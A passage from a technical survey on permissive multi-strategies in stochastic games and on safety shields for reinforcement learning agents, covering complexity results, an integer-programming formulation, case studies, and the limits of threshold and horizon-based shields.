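Replacing the coin with a many-sided die shows why the problem is hard. Each side leads to a different state with its own "risky" action. Allowing that action adds a known amount to the total crash probability, and forbidding it incurs a known penalty. The designer has to choose which actions to allow so that the total added risk stays within 0.05 and the total penalty for forbidding the rest is as low as possible. This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items that fits within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

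Dräger and colleagues also use the knapsack problem in their proof, but the other way round, so that packing an item corresponds to forbidding an action and the item's weight is the penalty. Their controller must reach a target with at least a certain probability, and it raises this probability by forbidding unhelpful actions. A randomised multi-strategy could forbid an action with some probability, which would be like packing a fraction of an item and would make the knapsack easy to fill. In the proof for dynamic penalties, the unhelpful action therefore leads back to the same state. Forbidding it with probability *x* incurs a penalty of *x* times the item's weight per visit, but the play can make 1/*x* visits on average, so a partial ban incurs the same expected penalty as a full one. The games in these proofs have no opponent, so the problem is NP-hard even for MDPs, whose optimal strategies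 take only polynomial time to compute.

For deterministic multi-strategies, the problem is also in NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A multi-strategy is sound if no compliant controller can violate the requirement, whatever the opponent does. The check can therefore treat the controller and the opponent as a single player trying to violate the requirement, which reduces the game to an MDP.

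For randomised multi-strategies, Dräger and colleagues show only that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. They express the existence of a suitable multi-strategy as a formula with unknown real numbers and apply a known algorithm for such formulas. They also explain why a better bound would be hard to prove. In one of their games, the multi-strategy must forbid two actions with probabilities whose product is at least *x*, and the penalty is the sum of the two probabilities, so the lowest possible penalty is 2√*x*. With several copies of this game, one can test whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. Finding a better bound than PSPACE for that problem is a long-standing open question.

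### Penalties in games without chance

Before penalties were used in stochastic games, *Measuring permissivity in finite games* (2009) introduced them for games without chance in which the goal is to reach a state. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) extended them to parity objectives, which constrain which states recur forever. They defined the penalty of a multi-strategy as its long-run average penalty per step and proved that a most permissive winning multi-strategy always exists. Deciding whether some multi-strategy has a penalty below a given number is in NP ∩ coNP, the same class as ordinary synthesis for stochastic games. Problems in this class cannot be NP-hard unless NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt.

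The method turns the game into one with ordinary strategies. Each move in the new game represents a set of allowed moves in the old one, and earns a negative reward that matches the penalty for the moves left out. The controller must then win the parity game and maximise its average reward. The algorithm takes time exponential in the number of priorities, but polynomial in the number of states and the size of the largest penalty.

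The long-run average makes this approach poorly suited to some of the games above, because forbidding an action finitely many times adds nothing to it. In the crossing game with waiting, a multi-strategy that forbids waiting from the start and one that forbids it after 100 waits both have a penalty of 0, because the vehicle spends the rest of the infinite play at the goal. The best average may also require unlimited memory. In an example by Bouyer and colleagues, a player earns 1 for each step it stays in one state but must visit another state infinitely often. By staying longer before each successive visit, it can achieve an average of 1. A player with finite memory can stay for at most some fixed number of steps *m* at a time, so its average is at most *m*/(*m* + 1).

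Parity objectives have no numerical limit such as 0.05, so the penalty is the only quantity to optimise. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) studies games without chance in which a controller must reach a target while keeping several quantities low, such as a vehicle's delay and energy use. If the quantities have a strict order of importance, so that the second matters only when the first is tied, deciding what the controller can guarantee takes polynomial time. If each quantity has its own limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the controller needs memory because its next move may depend on how much of each limit it has already used.

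Brihaye and Goeminne use these games to study permissive multi-strategies that must reach a target within a cost limit. Their results suggest that numerical trade-offs cause much of the difficulty, even without chance. When the number of costs is fixed, they can compute all the best trade-offs in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the values of the costs. Similarly, the knapsack problem is easy when the weights are small whole numbers.

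### The integer program

Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming to find optimal deterministic multi-strategies. The user describes the problem with linear inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a general-purpose solver finds the best solution. The program below is for static penalties and requires an expected total reward of at least *b*. It uses rewards scaled so that the total from any state is less than 1.

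Two groups of variables do most of the work. The variable *y*(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action *a* in state *s*, and 0 if it forbids it. The variable *x*(*s*) stands for the reward that the multi-strategy guarantees from state *s*. With *s̄* as the initial state, the program minimises

Σ ψ(*s*, *a*) · (1 − *y*(*s*, *a*)) − *x*(*s̄*)

subject to eight constraints:

1. *x*(*s̄*) ≥ *b*.
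2. Σ *y*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 1, summed over the actions in each controller state *s*.
3. *x*(*s*) ≤ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ δ(*s*, *a*)(*t*) · *x*(*t*) + (1 − *y*(*s*, *a*)) for each action in a controller state.
4. *x*(*s*) ≤ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ δ(*s*, *a*)(*t*) · *x*(*t*) for each action in an opponent state.
5. *x*(*s*) ≤ α(*s*), where α(*s*) is 0 or 1.
6. *y*(*s*, *a*) = 1 − α(*s*) + Σ β(*s*, *a*, *t*), summed over the possible next states *t*, where each β is 0 or 1.
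7. *y*(*s*, *a*) = 1 for each action in an opponent state.
8. γ(*t*) < γ(*s*) + (1 − β(*s*, *a*, *t*)) + *r*(*s*, *a*) for each possible next state *t*, where each γ is between 0 and 1.

The sum being minimised is the static penalty, and the term −*x*(*s̄*) should only break ties in favour of a higher reward. Dräger and colleagues scale every non-zero penalty to at least 1 for this purpose, but different totals must also differ by at least 1, which they do if the penalties are whole numbers.

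Constraint 1 is the requirement, and constraint 2 leaves the controller at least one action in every state. Constraints 3 and 4 limit *x*(*s*) to what the least favourable allowed action yields, which is its immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the average value of the next states. This worst-case limit applies to the controller's choices as well as the opponent's, because a sound multi-strategy must meet the requirement whichever allowed actions the controller picks. If an action is forbidden, the term 1 − *y*(*s*, *a*) adds 1 to the right-hand side of constraint 3. No state has a value above 1, so the constraint then has no effect for that action.

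Constraints 5 to 8 deal with loops that earn no reward. Suppose the vehicle at *h* can wait there, which earns nothing, or take the detour, which earns 0.9. If the program allows both, constraint 3 gives *x*(*h*) ≤ *x*(*h*) for waiting and *x*(*h*) ≤ 0.9 for the detour. The solver could then set *x*(*h*) to 0.9, even though a vehicle that waits forever earns 0.

The remaining constraints rule this out by giving each state a rank γ(*s*). If *x*(*s*) is above 0, constraint 5 forces α(*s*) to be 1. Constraint 6 then selects exactly one possible next state for each allowed action, and constraint 7 extends this to all of the opponent's actions. If the action earns no reward, constraint 8 requires the selected state to have a lower rank than *s*. Waiting can only lead from *h* back to *h*, so *h* would need a lower rank than itself. The program must therefore forbid waiting or set *x*(*h*) to 0.

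In larger games, the ranks ensure that every state with a positive value has some chance of leading to a reward, whatever the opponent and the compliant controller do. After an action without reward, either some possible next state has a higher value than the current one, or all of them have the same value and the selected one has a lower rank. A path that follows these states never repeats a state, so in a finite game it must reach an action that earns a reward.

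For an upper limit, such as a crash probability of at most 0.05, Dräger and colleagues reverse the sign of the rewards and use the same approach. For the crossing game, writing the inequalities directly is simpler. Let *u*(*s*) be an upper bound on the crash probability from state *s*. The opponent's "push" requires *u*(*e*) ≥ 0.05 + 0.95 *u*(*h*). If the program allows "cut", it also needs *u*(*h*) ≥ *u*(*e*). Together these give *u*(*h*) ≥ 1, which exceeds the limit, so the program must forbid "cut". Loops are not a problem with upper limits, because a wrong value of *u* that satisfies the inequalities can only overstate the crash probability.

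Dynamic penalties need further variables for the local penalty in each state and the expected penalty from that state onward. The program minimises the expected penalty from the initial state. To switch off the inequality for a forbidden action, it subtracts a constant at least as large as any finite penalty that a deterministic multi-strategy can incur. Dräger and colleagues give a formula for a safe constant, but its value grows very quickly. For the crossing game, with four states and a smallest probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 400 million when the largest local penalty is 1. They note that a smaller constant still produces a sound multi-strategy, though possibly not the most permissive one.

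### Approximating randomised multi-strategies

The same program cannot handle randomised multi-strategies, because multiplying the unknown probability of a set by the unknown value of what follows would make the program nonlinear. Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities to multiples of 1/*M* for some whole number *M*, then translate the problem into one about deterministic multi-strategies in a larger game.

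The translation works because no state needs a mixture of more than two sets. Each set corresponds to a point in the plane, with its guaranteed reward on the horizontal axis and its penalty on the vertical axis. A random mixture of sets corresponds to a point in the polygon that these points span. Moving straight down from that point to the edge of the polygon keeps the reward the same and does not raise the penalty. A point on the edge is a mixture of at most two corners, and so of at most two sets.

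The larger game then needs only a few extra states for each controller state. For *M* = 10, the game moves randomly to one of four extra states, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the program selects which of the two sets to use at each. To give a set a probability of 0.4, it uses that set at the 0.3 state and at one of the 0.1 states. Every multiple of 0.1 up to 1 can be formed this way.

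For static penalties, Dräger and colleagues prove that the result is within ε of the optimum if *M* is at least the sum of all penalties divided by ε. In the crossing game, *M* = 100 guarantees an error of at most 0.01. The best permitted value of *q* is then 0.51, which gives a penalty of 0.49 instead of 0.487. For dynamic penalties, they prove that a large enough *M* exists but give no formula for it.

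### Case studies

Dräger and colleagues added the method to PRISM-games and tested it on six kinds of model. The times below, in seconds, are for computing deterministic multi-strategies with the solver Gurobi and, for comparison, for computing a single strategy. They gave Gurobi extra constraints to narrow its search.

| Model | States | Requirement | Penalty | Single strategy | Multi-strategy |
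| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud services | 34,953 | deploy on preferred machines with probability at least 0.999 | 0.01 (dynamic) | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Android stock monitor | 23,137 | expected response time at most 10,000 | 0.0013 (static) | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Local energy grid | 62,245 | user deviates with probability at most 0.1 | 52 (static) | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| Local energy grid | 62,245 | user deviates with probability at most 0.01 | 186 (static) | 0.04 | 12.27 |
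| Futures investor | 21,593 | expected profit at least 8.99 | 1 (static) | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| Team formation | 96,666 | finish a task with probability at least 0.9999 | 0.890 (dynamic) | 0.83 | 3.84 |
| Sensor network | 1,240 | reach consensus with probability at least 0.9999 | 2 (static) | 0.05 | 1.65 |

The multi-strategies took between about 3 and 300 times as long to compute as the single strategies. The number of states does not by itself explain the computing time, since the largest model took under 4 seconds and the investor model, with less than a quarter as many states, took 209. Dräger and colleagues point to the number of actions in controller states, because each action adds integer variables, which take a solver the most time.

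The meaning of a penalty depends on the model. For the cloud services, the low dynamic penalty shows that the controller loses freedom only in unlikely runs. The multi-strategy for the Android application always offers at least two data sources, in case one fails. An investor who buys shares immediately can then act freely and still expect 90% of the maximum profit. In the energy grid, a selfish user gains by ignoring a random delay that is meant to spread the load. Restricting such a user enough to reduce the deviation probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 52 to 186.

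A second solver, CPLEX, sometimes reported a multi-strategy as optimal when it was not, which Dräger and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. They saw no such errors with Gurobi. Checking a finished deterministic multi-strategy only requires solving an MDP, so a user can test its soundness without relying on the solver. Both solvers produce a series of improving solutions, so a user can stop early with a multi-strategy that is sound but more restrictive than necessary.

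For randomised multi-strategies with *M* = 100, the cloud model with 8,841 states grew to 29,447. The solver found a proven optimal randomised multi-strategy within five minutes only for an Android model with 49 states, where the static penalty fell from 1.01 for the best deterministic multi-strategy to 0.91 with *M* = 100 and 0.903 with *M* = 300. In the sensor network, the penalty fell from 2 to 0.38 with *M* = 100, but only to 1.9 with *M* = 200. Every multiple of 1/100 is also a multiple of 1/200, so the optimum for *M* = 200 is at most 0.38, and the solver was still far from it when the time ran out.

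## Turning a solved game into a shield around a learning agent

Dräger and colleagues needed an integer program because a limit on total risk makes the actions allowed in one state of a game depend on those allowed in others. A shield usually checks each action separately, using values already computed by value iteration.

A shield is a program that runs alongside a controller and blocks any of its actions that a model of the environment classifies as unsafe. The controller makes all other decisions, and it can be a neural network that nobody understands in detail.

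In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields, which correct the outputs of a reactive system (a program or circuit that responds continually to inputs) while it runs. They argued that this is practical because the critical properties of a complex system tend to be few and easy to specify. They tested the method on two hardware designs and a set of common specification patterns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues placed a shield around a learning agent. They required the shield to enforce the specification during and after training, and to restrict the agent as little as possible.

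### From a specification to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out at all times. The tank must never run dry or overflow. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield handles safety, and building it takes four steps:

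1. Translate the specification into an automaton that tracks whatever part of the past matters. Here it records the valve's setting and how recently it changed.
2. Build a safety abstraction of the environment. For the tank, this covers the water level and how fast it can change, but not the energy use.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the controller sets the valve and the environment picks the next water level within the abstraction's limits. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
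4. Compute the largest safe multi-strategy for this game. In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that this multi-strategy allows.

The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow without outflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres.

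Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way blocks no more actions than necessary. For every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far in which the agent could not rule out a violation after taking that action. The proof also shows that a cruder abstraction makes the shield block more, because more environments fit it. If the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on.

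Leaving out details irrelevant to safety can greatly shrink the model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model includes which dots are left, but the dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. Omitting them shrank the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

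### The risk of an action

In the tank game, each action is either safe or unsafe. If a small risk is acceptable, the shield needs a number for each action instead. The risk of action *a* in state *s* is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes *a* now and follows the safest strategy afterwards, against the worst opponent:

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ δ(*s*, *a*)(*s′*) · V(*s′*), summed over the possible next states *s′*

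Value iteration computes these averages anyway, and a shield stores them all in a table.

A threshold shield allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed number ε. In the crossing game, "cut" leads to *e*, so its risk is V(*e*) = 0.05.

| Action at *h* | Risk | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| detour | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| cut | 0.05 | allowed | blocked |

Under the stricter shield, the agent must always detour. The result also depends on how the model treats the other driver. If the driver pushes with a known probability *q* and yields otherwise, the model can treat the driver's choice as random, and the risk of cutting is 0.01 + 0.04*q*. For a driver who pushes a quarter of the time, the risk is 0.02, which is still above the threshold of 0.01. The shield would allow cutting only if the driver never pushed.

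Judging actions one by one makes the shield easy to compute, but a threshold then can't distinguish between actions with equal risk. In the coin game, "risky" has risk 0.1 at both *L* and *R*, and a multi-strategy can keep the total crash probability at 0.05 by allowing "risky" at only one of them. A threshold of 0.05 blocks it at both states, and a threshold of 0.1 allows it at both. A threshold also doesn't limit how often the agent takes an allowed risk, so it doesn't necessarily bound the risk of a whole run.

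Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows *a* in *s* if

λ · risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in *s*

for a chosen factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with λ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With λ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Relative thresholds suit states in which every option is dangerous. Suppose a skidding car can brake, with risk 0.3, or swerve, with risk 0.4. An absolute threshold of 0.05 blocks both, but a relative shield with λ = 0.5 allows both. Relative thresholds work badly when one action has no risk. In the crossing game, the smallest risk is 0, so a relative shield blocks "cut" for every λ above 0, even if a push caused a crash only one time in a million.

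A relative shield never blocks the safest action. Jansen and colleagues use this to prove that the shield leaves the lowest achievable risk from each state unchanged, so they can compute the allowed actions for each state independently. They also consider a stricter absolute threshold, with risk calculated by assuming that the agent later makes the worst choices instead of the safest. In the crossing game, the worst later choice is to keep cutting until a crash, so "cut" has a risk of 1 and the shield blocks it at every threshold below 1.

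### The look-ahead horizon and the fallback

Many shields count only accidents within the next *h* steps. Könighofer and colleagues explain in their 2025 survey of the field that if something can go wrong with a small probability at every step, it will eventually go wrong with probability 1, so a shield that looks ahead forever would be almost as strict as one that permits no risk. They suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time an emergency procedure needs. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in an estimated model build up over longer horizons.

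A finite horizon also simplifies the computation. Each round of value iteration covers one more step, so for a horizon of *h* the shield runs *h* − 1 rounds and uses the resulting estimates in place of V in the formula for risk. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

The horizon must be long enough to include the danger. In the crossing game, a horizon of 1 covers the move from *h* to *e* but not the other driver's reply, so "cut" appears to have risk 0. A horizon of 2 gives the correct risk of 0.05. A longer horizon doesn't change this while the detour is open, because the safest strategy takes the detour right after the cut. If the detour closes permanently, the vehicle has to keep cutting, and the risk grows from 0.05 within 2 steps to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, within 10.

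With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 10, the shield would now block the vehicle's only action. It therefore needs a fallback, a rule for states in which no action meets the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues mention carrying out a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. In the crossing game, the safest available action is "cut", the one the shield blocked, so a fallback cannot make a state safe when it has no safe action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead verifies in advance that the shield can offer a safe action in every state.

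While the agent runs, the shield looks up the current state and compares the stored risks with the threshold. An engineer can change the threshold at any time without solving the game again. Jansen and colleagues relax the threshold when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it isn't allowed.

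| | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent receives | the allowed actions, before choosing | the executed action and its reward, afterwards |
| Final choice | always the agent's | the shield's, if it blocks the agent's choice |
| Suitable algorithms | those that accept a list of forbidden actions | any, including a finished policy |
| Main difficulty | some algorithms cannot use the list | crediting a replaced action |

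Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that take forbidden actions as an extra input, so a pre-shield is easy to add. A post-shield works even if the agent has no information about it, but its corrections can slow exploration and obscure which actions led to which rewards.

Suppose an agent in the crossing game has a post-shield with a threshold of 0.01. It chooses "cut", the shield carries out "detour" instead, and the reward is 0. The designer has to decide what the agent should learn from this:

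- Credit only "detour", the action that actually happened. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action. The agent's estimate for "cut" then stays where it started, so if it started high, the agent may keep choosing "cut" and the shield will keep replacing it.
- Credit "cut" with the reward of 0 as well. The agent learns that both choices are worth the same, which is true only while the shield is on.
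- Punish "cut" with a negative reward. The agent learns to avoid it without ever having caused a crash, but its estimate now reflects the punishment. If the designer later raises the threshold to 0.05, the agent may never find out that cutting earns 1.

Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action and discuss both ways of treating the rejected one. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first one it allows. This keeps the agent closer to its own preferences and lets it update its estimates for several actions at once.

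### Convergence under a shield

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield preserves this guarantee. They treat the environment and the shield together as a new MDP. A pre-shield removes actions, and a post-shield changes what some actions do. Since the result is still an ordinary MDP, these algorithms converge on it too.

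The argument requires the agent to observe any memory that the shield uses. In the tank example, whether the valve may close depends on both the water level and how recently the valve opened, so the agent must observe both. The agent needs no extra information if the allowed actions depend only on the state it already observes. The argument also requires the shield's corrections to follow a fixed rule. A post-shield may choose a replacement at random, but only with probabilities that stay the same over time. A threshold that changes with the agent's progress breaks this condition unless the rule for changing it is part of the state.

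The policy the agent converges to is optimal only among those the shield allows, and only for the agent's reward. In the crossing game with a threshold of 0.05, the highest total reward comes from cutting at every visit until the vehicle crashes. An algorithm that converges will learn this policy unless the reward penalizes crashing.

The proof does not cover how fast the agent learns. It also gives no guarantee for algorithms that lack their own convergence proof, which generally includes those based on deep neural networks. It does not apply if the other driver also learns, because the transition probabilities then change over time.

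### Learning inside one permissive strategy after another

An agent that learns inside a single sound multi-strategy may miss a better policy that is also safe but that the multi-strategy excludes. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) addresses this by using several multi-strategies in turn. It assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but that only a lower and an upper bound are known for the cost of each action. For example, a robot may know how a janitor tends to move around a building, but not how much fuel it will use on each type of floor.

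They first considered describing all safe deterministic strategies at once by listing the combinations of actions that together exceed the risk limit. They prove that the number of such combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states. Instead, they repeat the following steps:

1. Find a sound multi-strategy that allows a strategy not yet tested. A constraint solver does this, using conditions much like those in the integer program by Dräger and colleagues.
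2. Let the agent explore inside this multi-strategy with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and record the real costs.
3. Compute the lowest cost that any strategy could achieve, safe or not, using the lower bounds for actions that the agent has not tried.
4. Stop if the agent's best strategy is cheap enough or matches this lowest cost. Otherwise exclude the strategies already tested and start again.

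Every strategy the agent tries meets the limit on total risk, which a threshold shield does not guarantee. Junges and colleagues also prove that the method is complete, meaning that it eventually covers all safe strategies, but in the worst case it has to go through every one of them.

They tested a prototype on three kinds of problem. Each range below runs from the lowest conceivable cost to the cost of the best strategy learned so far, and each time is the total spent computing multi-strategies.

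| Problem | States | Risk limit | Optimal safe cost | After round 1 | After the last reported round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 (813 s) | 84 to 88.6 (round 2, 2,578 s) |
| Follow a line | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 715.4 to 717.1 (41 s) | 715.9 to 716.5 (round 13, 306 s) |
| Explore and stay in contact | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 0.42 to 163.1 (15 s) | 0.42 to 78.2 (round 7, 1,319 s) |

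The janitor robot found an optimal strategy in the first round, but the method could not confirm this because an unsafe strategy might have cost only 84. The gap was much wider for the explorer, which can save almost all its energy by never contacting its controller, though this breaks the safety requirement.

These computing times are long for such small models. Jansen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later argued that probabilistic shields are preferable because permissive strategies take a lot of computation and several of them have to be deployed.

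Junges and colleagues also found that a solver that maximises the number of allowed actions often confines the agent to a small part of the model, then allows every action in the states the agent can no longer reach. Static penalties have the same flaw because they also include states that the play never visits.

### Early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields that permit no risk in four settings. In the three with reported times, computing a shield took about two seconds or less. Two of the settings were grid worlds where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One world also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the world with the opponent, the only version to find the best path used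 a ranked list of three actions and no punishment for rejected ones. This suggests that such punishment can hurt learning, although it is a single result from a small grid.

In their driving simulation, a car steered by a neural network had to circle a block without touching the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank example, agents with and without a shield both learned the best policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

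The shield made no difference to the score in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. It enforced only two rules: the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without a diver while it still had enough oxygen. The experiment still showed that a shield doesn't have to process screen images to protect an agent that learns from them. The shield read the oxygen level and the other facts it needed directly from the simulator.

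Jansen and colleagues moved on to shields that allow some risk. They estimated the probabilities of the ghosts' moves in Pac-Man from how often the ghosts made each move in small mazes, which turned the model into an MDP. The shield applied a relative threshold to the risk of being caught within the next 10 steps and relaxed the threshold when progress stalled. The player earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step, and an episode ended with 500 points for collecting every dot or a loss of 500 for being caught. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

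| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it hardly helped the player win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that 10 steps of look-ahead are too few to avoid being surrounded. Another simplification may have contributed. To save time, they compute the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results as if the risks were independent. A player in a corridor between two ghosts can escape either one by moving towards the other, so each separate risk may be low even though the player is trapped.

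In a second experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. The shield protected only the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the average score was −186 and the win rate was 0.16. These rose to −27.6 and 0.31 with two protected crossings, 303 and 0.59 with four, and 420 and 0.71 with eight. Protecting more crossings had little further effect, so a shield may not need to cover the whole environment.

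All these scores measure the agent and the shield together, so they don't show how much of the improvement during training came from the agent's own learning. The agents were also simple. The Pac-Man agent knew only the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was about to catch it or was one step away.

Könighofer and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with a modern algorithm. A drone had to deliver packages while a second drone, modelled as an opponent, tried to collide with it. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety requirement and learned much faster than the unshielded one, though both ended with a similar reward. The survey describes recent uses in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps. Shields can now handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger models.

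### Dependence on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to be safe without it. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training because even punishing the agent for rejected actions does not guarantee that its final policy will avoid them.

This matters less to a designer who treats the shield as a permanent part of the system. A table lookup takes little time, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that the reward can be simpler when the agent does not also have to learn safety from it. Training without a shield does not reliably produce a safe agent. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, and in the survey's experiment with wind, the unshielded drone settled on a narrow route with a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

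Designers who want the agent to depend less on the shield can punish rejected actions, or switch the shield off gradually so that the agent learns to imitate it, but switching it off also removes its guarantee. Dependence is most serious when the shield could fail while the agent keeps running. If a real submarine's shield relied on an oxygen sensor and the sensor broke, the agent would have to decide when to surface, and it might never have learned how.

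## What a shield guarantees when the model is right

Suppose the model behind a shield is exactly right, with every transition in place and every probability correct. A designer could still mean three different things by calling the shield safe:

- Strict safety: the agent never reaches an unsafe state.
- Limited risk per action: every action that the shield allows has a risk of at most ε.
- Limited risk per run: the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a fixed limit, whatever the agent does within the shield.

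A threshold shield with ε = 0 provides all three guarantees if the run starts in a state where safety is possible. It then allows the same actions as the largest safe multi-strategy. With any threshold above 0, the shield guarantees only that the risk of each action is limited.

### How small risks add up

In the crossing game, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows "cut" on every visit to *h*. The risk of a cut is calculated as if the vehicle takes the detour afterwards, but the shield does not enforce this. Against a driver who always pushes, a vehicle that cuts ten times crashes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though each cut meets the threshold.

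A designer who knows how long a run lasts can correct for this. The crash probability of a run is at most the lowest achievable risk at the start, V(*s*₀), plus the sum of the extra risks that its actions add on average. With at most *n* decisions and a threshold of ε, the risk is therefore at most V(*s*₀) + *n*ε. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.05 over 100 decisions from a safe start, this bound requires a threshold of at most 0.0005. Such a threshold blocks "cut" entirely, although a vehicle could cut once and stay within the 0.05 limit.

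The same threshold is too strict for the coin game. It blocks "risky" at both *L* and *R*, although a limit of 0.05 on the whole run allows it at one of them. A fixed threshold doesn't account for the fact that one run of the crossing game can contain many risky actions, or that each risky action in the coin game matters only half the time.

### Risk beyond the horizon

Even limiting the risk of each action can fail to keep a system safe if the shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose a vehicle can enter a one-way tunnel that takes 12 steps to drive through, including the step that enters it, and the last step causes a crash with probability 0.5. With a horizon of 10 steps, entering the tunnel has a computed risk of 0, so the shield allows it at any threshold. After two steps, the crash comes within the horizon and the computed risk rises to 0.5. By then the vehicle can only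 drive on, so no fallback can lower the risk.

A finite horizon amounts to stopping value iteration early, which can only underestimate the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. A horizon of 10 still gives the correct probability of an accident within the next 10 steps, which is enough to limit the risk per action if the run ends by then. If the run continues longer, the shield can let the agent repeatedly put off the same danger until it is unavoidable.

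### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Most people who accept some risk presumably want to limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) examines how much freedom a shield can leave an agent under such a limit, ν. Its models have no opponent, and a policy is safe if it reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ν.

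At each step, their shield receives the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, which can be a random mixture of actions. It either accepts the choice or restricts it to the actions with the lowest risk. The history includes the agent's earlier mixtures, because an agent that cuts with probability 0.01 takes much less risk than one that always cuts, even if both happen to cut.

Heck and colleagues define two strong guarantees:

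- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results from the shield's corrections is safe.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes any of its choices.

For ν = 0, a shield that allows only the safest actions has both guarantees. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is provably a five-state model for which no shield has both.

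The coin game, with its limit of 0.05, illustrates the proof. Take an agent that would choose "risky" at both *L* and *R*, and would therefore crash with probability 0.1. The coin sends it to *L*, where it proposes "risky".

- If the shield rejects this choice, it also rejects it for an agent that would have been careful at *R*. That agent crashes with probability 0.05 and is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
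- If the shield accepts it, it must reject "risky" at *R* to keep the total risk at 0.05. But then it also rejects "risky" at *R* for an agent that would have been careful at *L*, and that agent is safe too.

One agent takes the risk only at *L*, and another takes it at both *L* and *R*. When the coin lands on *L*, both have the same history and propose the same action. They differ only in what they would have done at *R*, which the history doesn't show, so the shield can't distinguish them, however much computation it uses.

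In the published model, the risky actions lead to an unsafe state with probability 1 and the limit is 0.5. Every step of the proof still holds if that probability is 0.1 and the limit is 0.05. To cover other limits, Heck and colleagues add a step before the game so that the whole run meets the limit ν exactly when the original game meets the limit 0.5. The result also applies to stochastic games in general, because they include MDPs.

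### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

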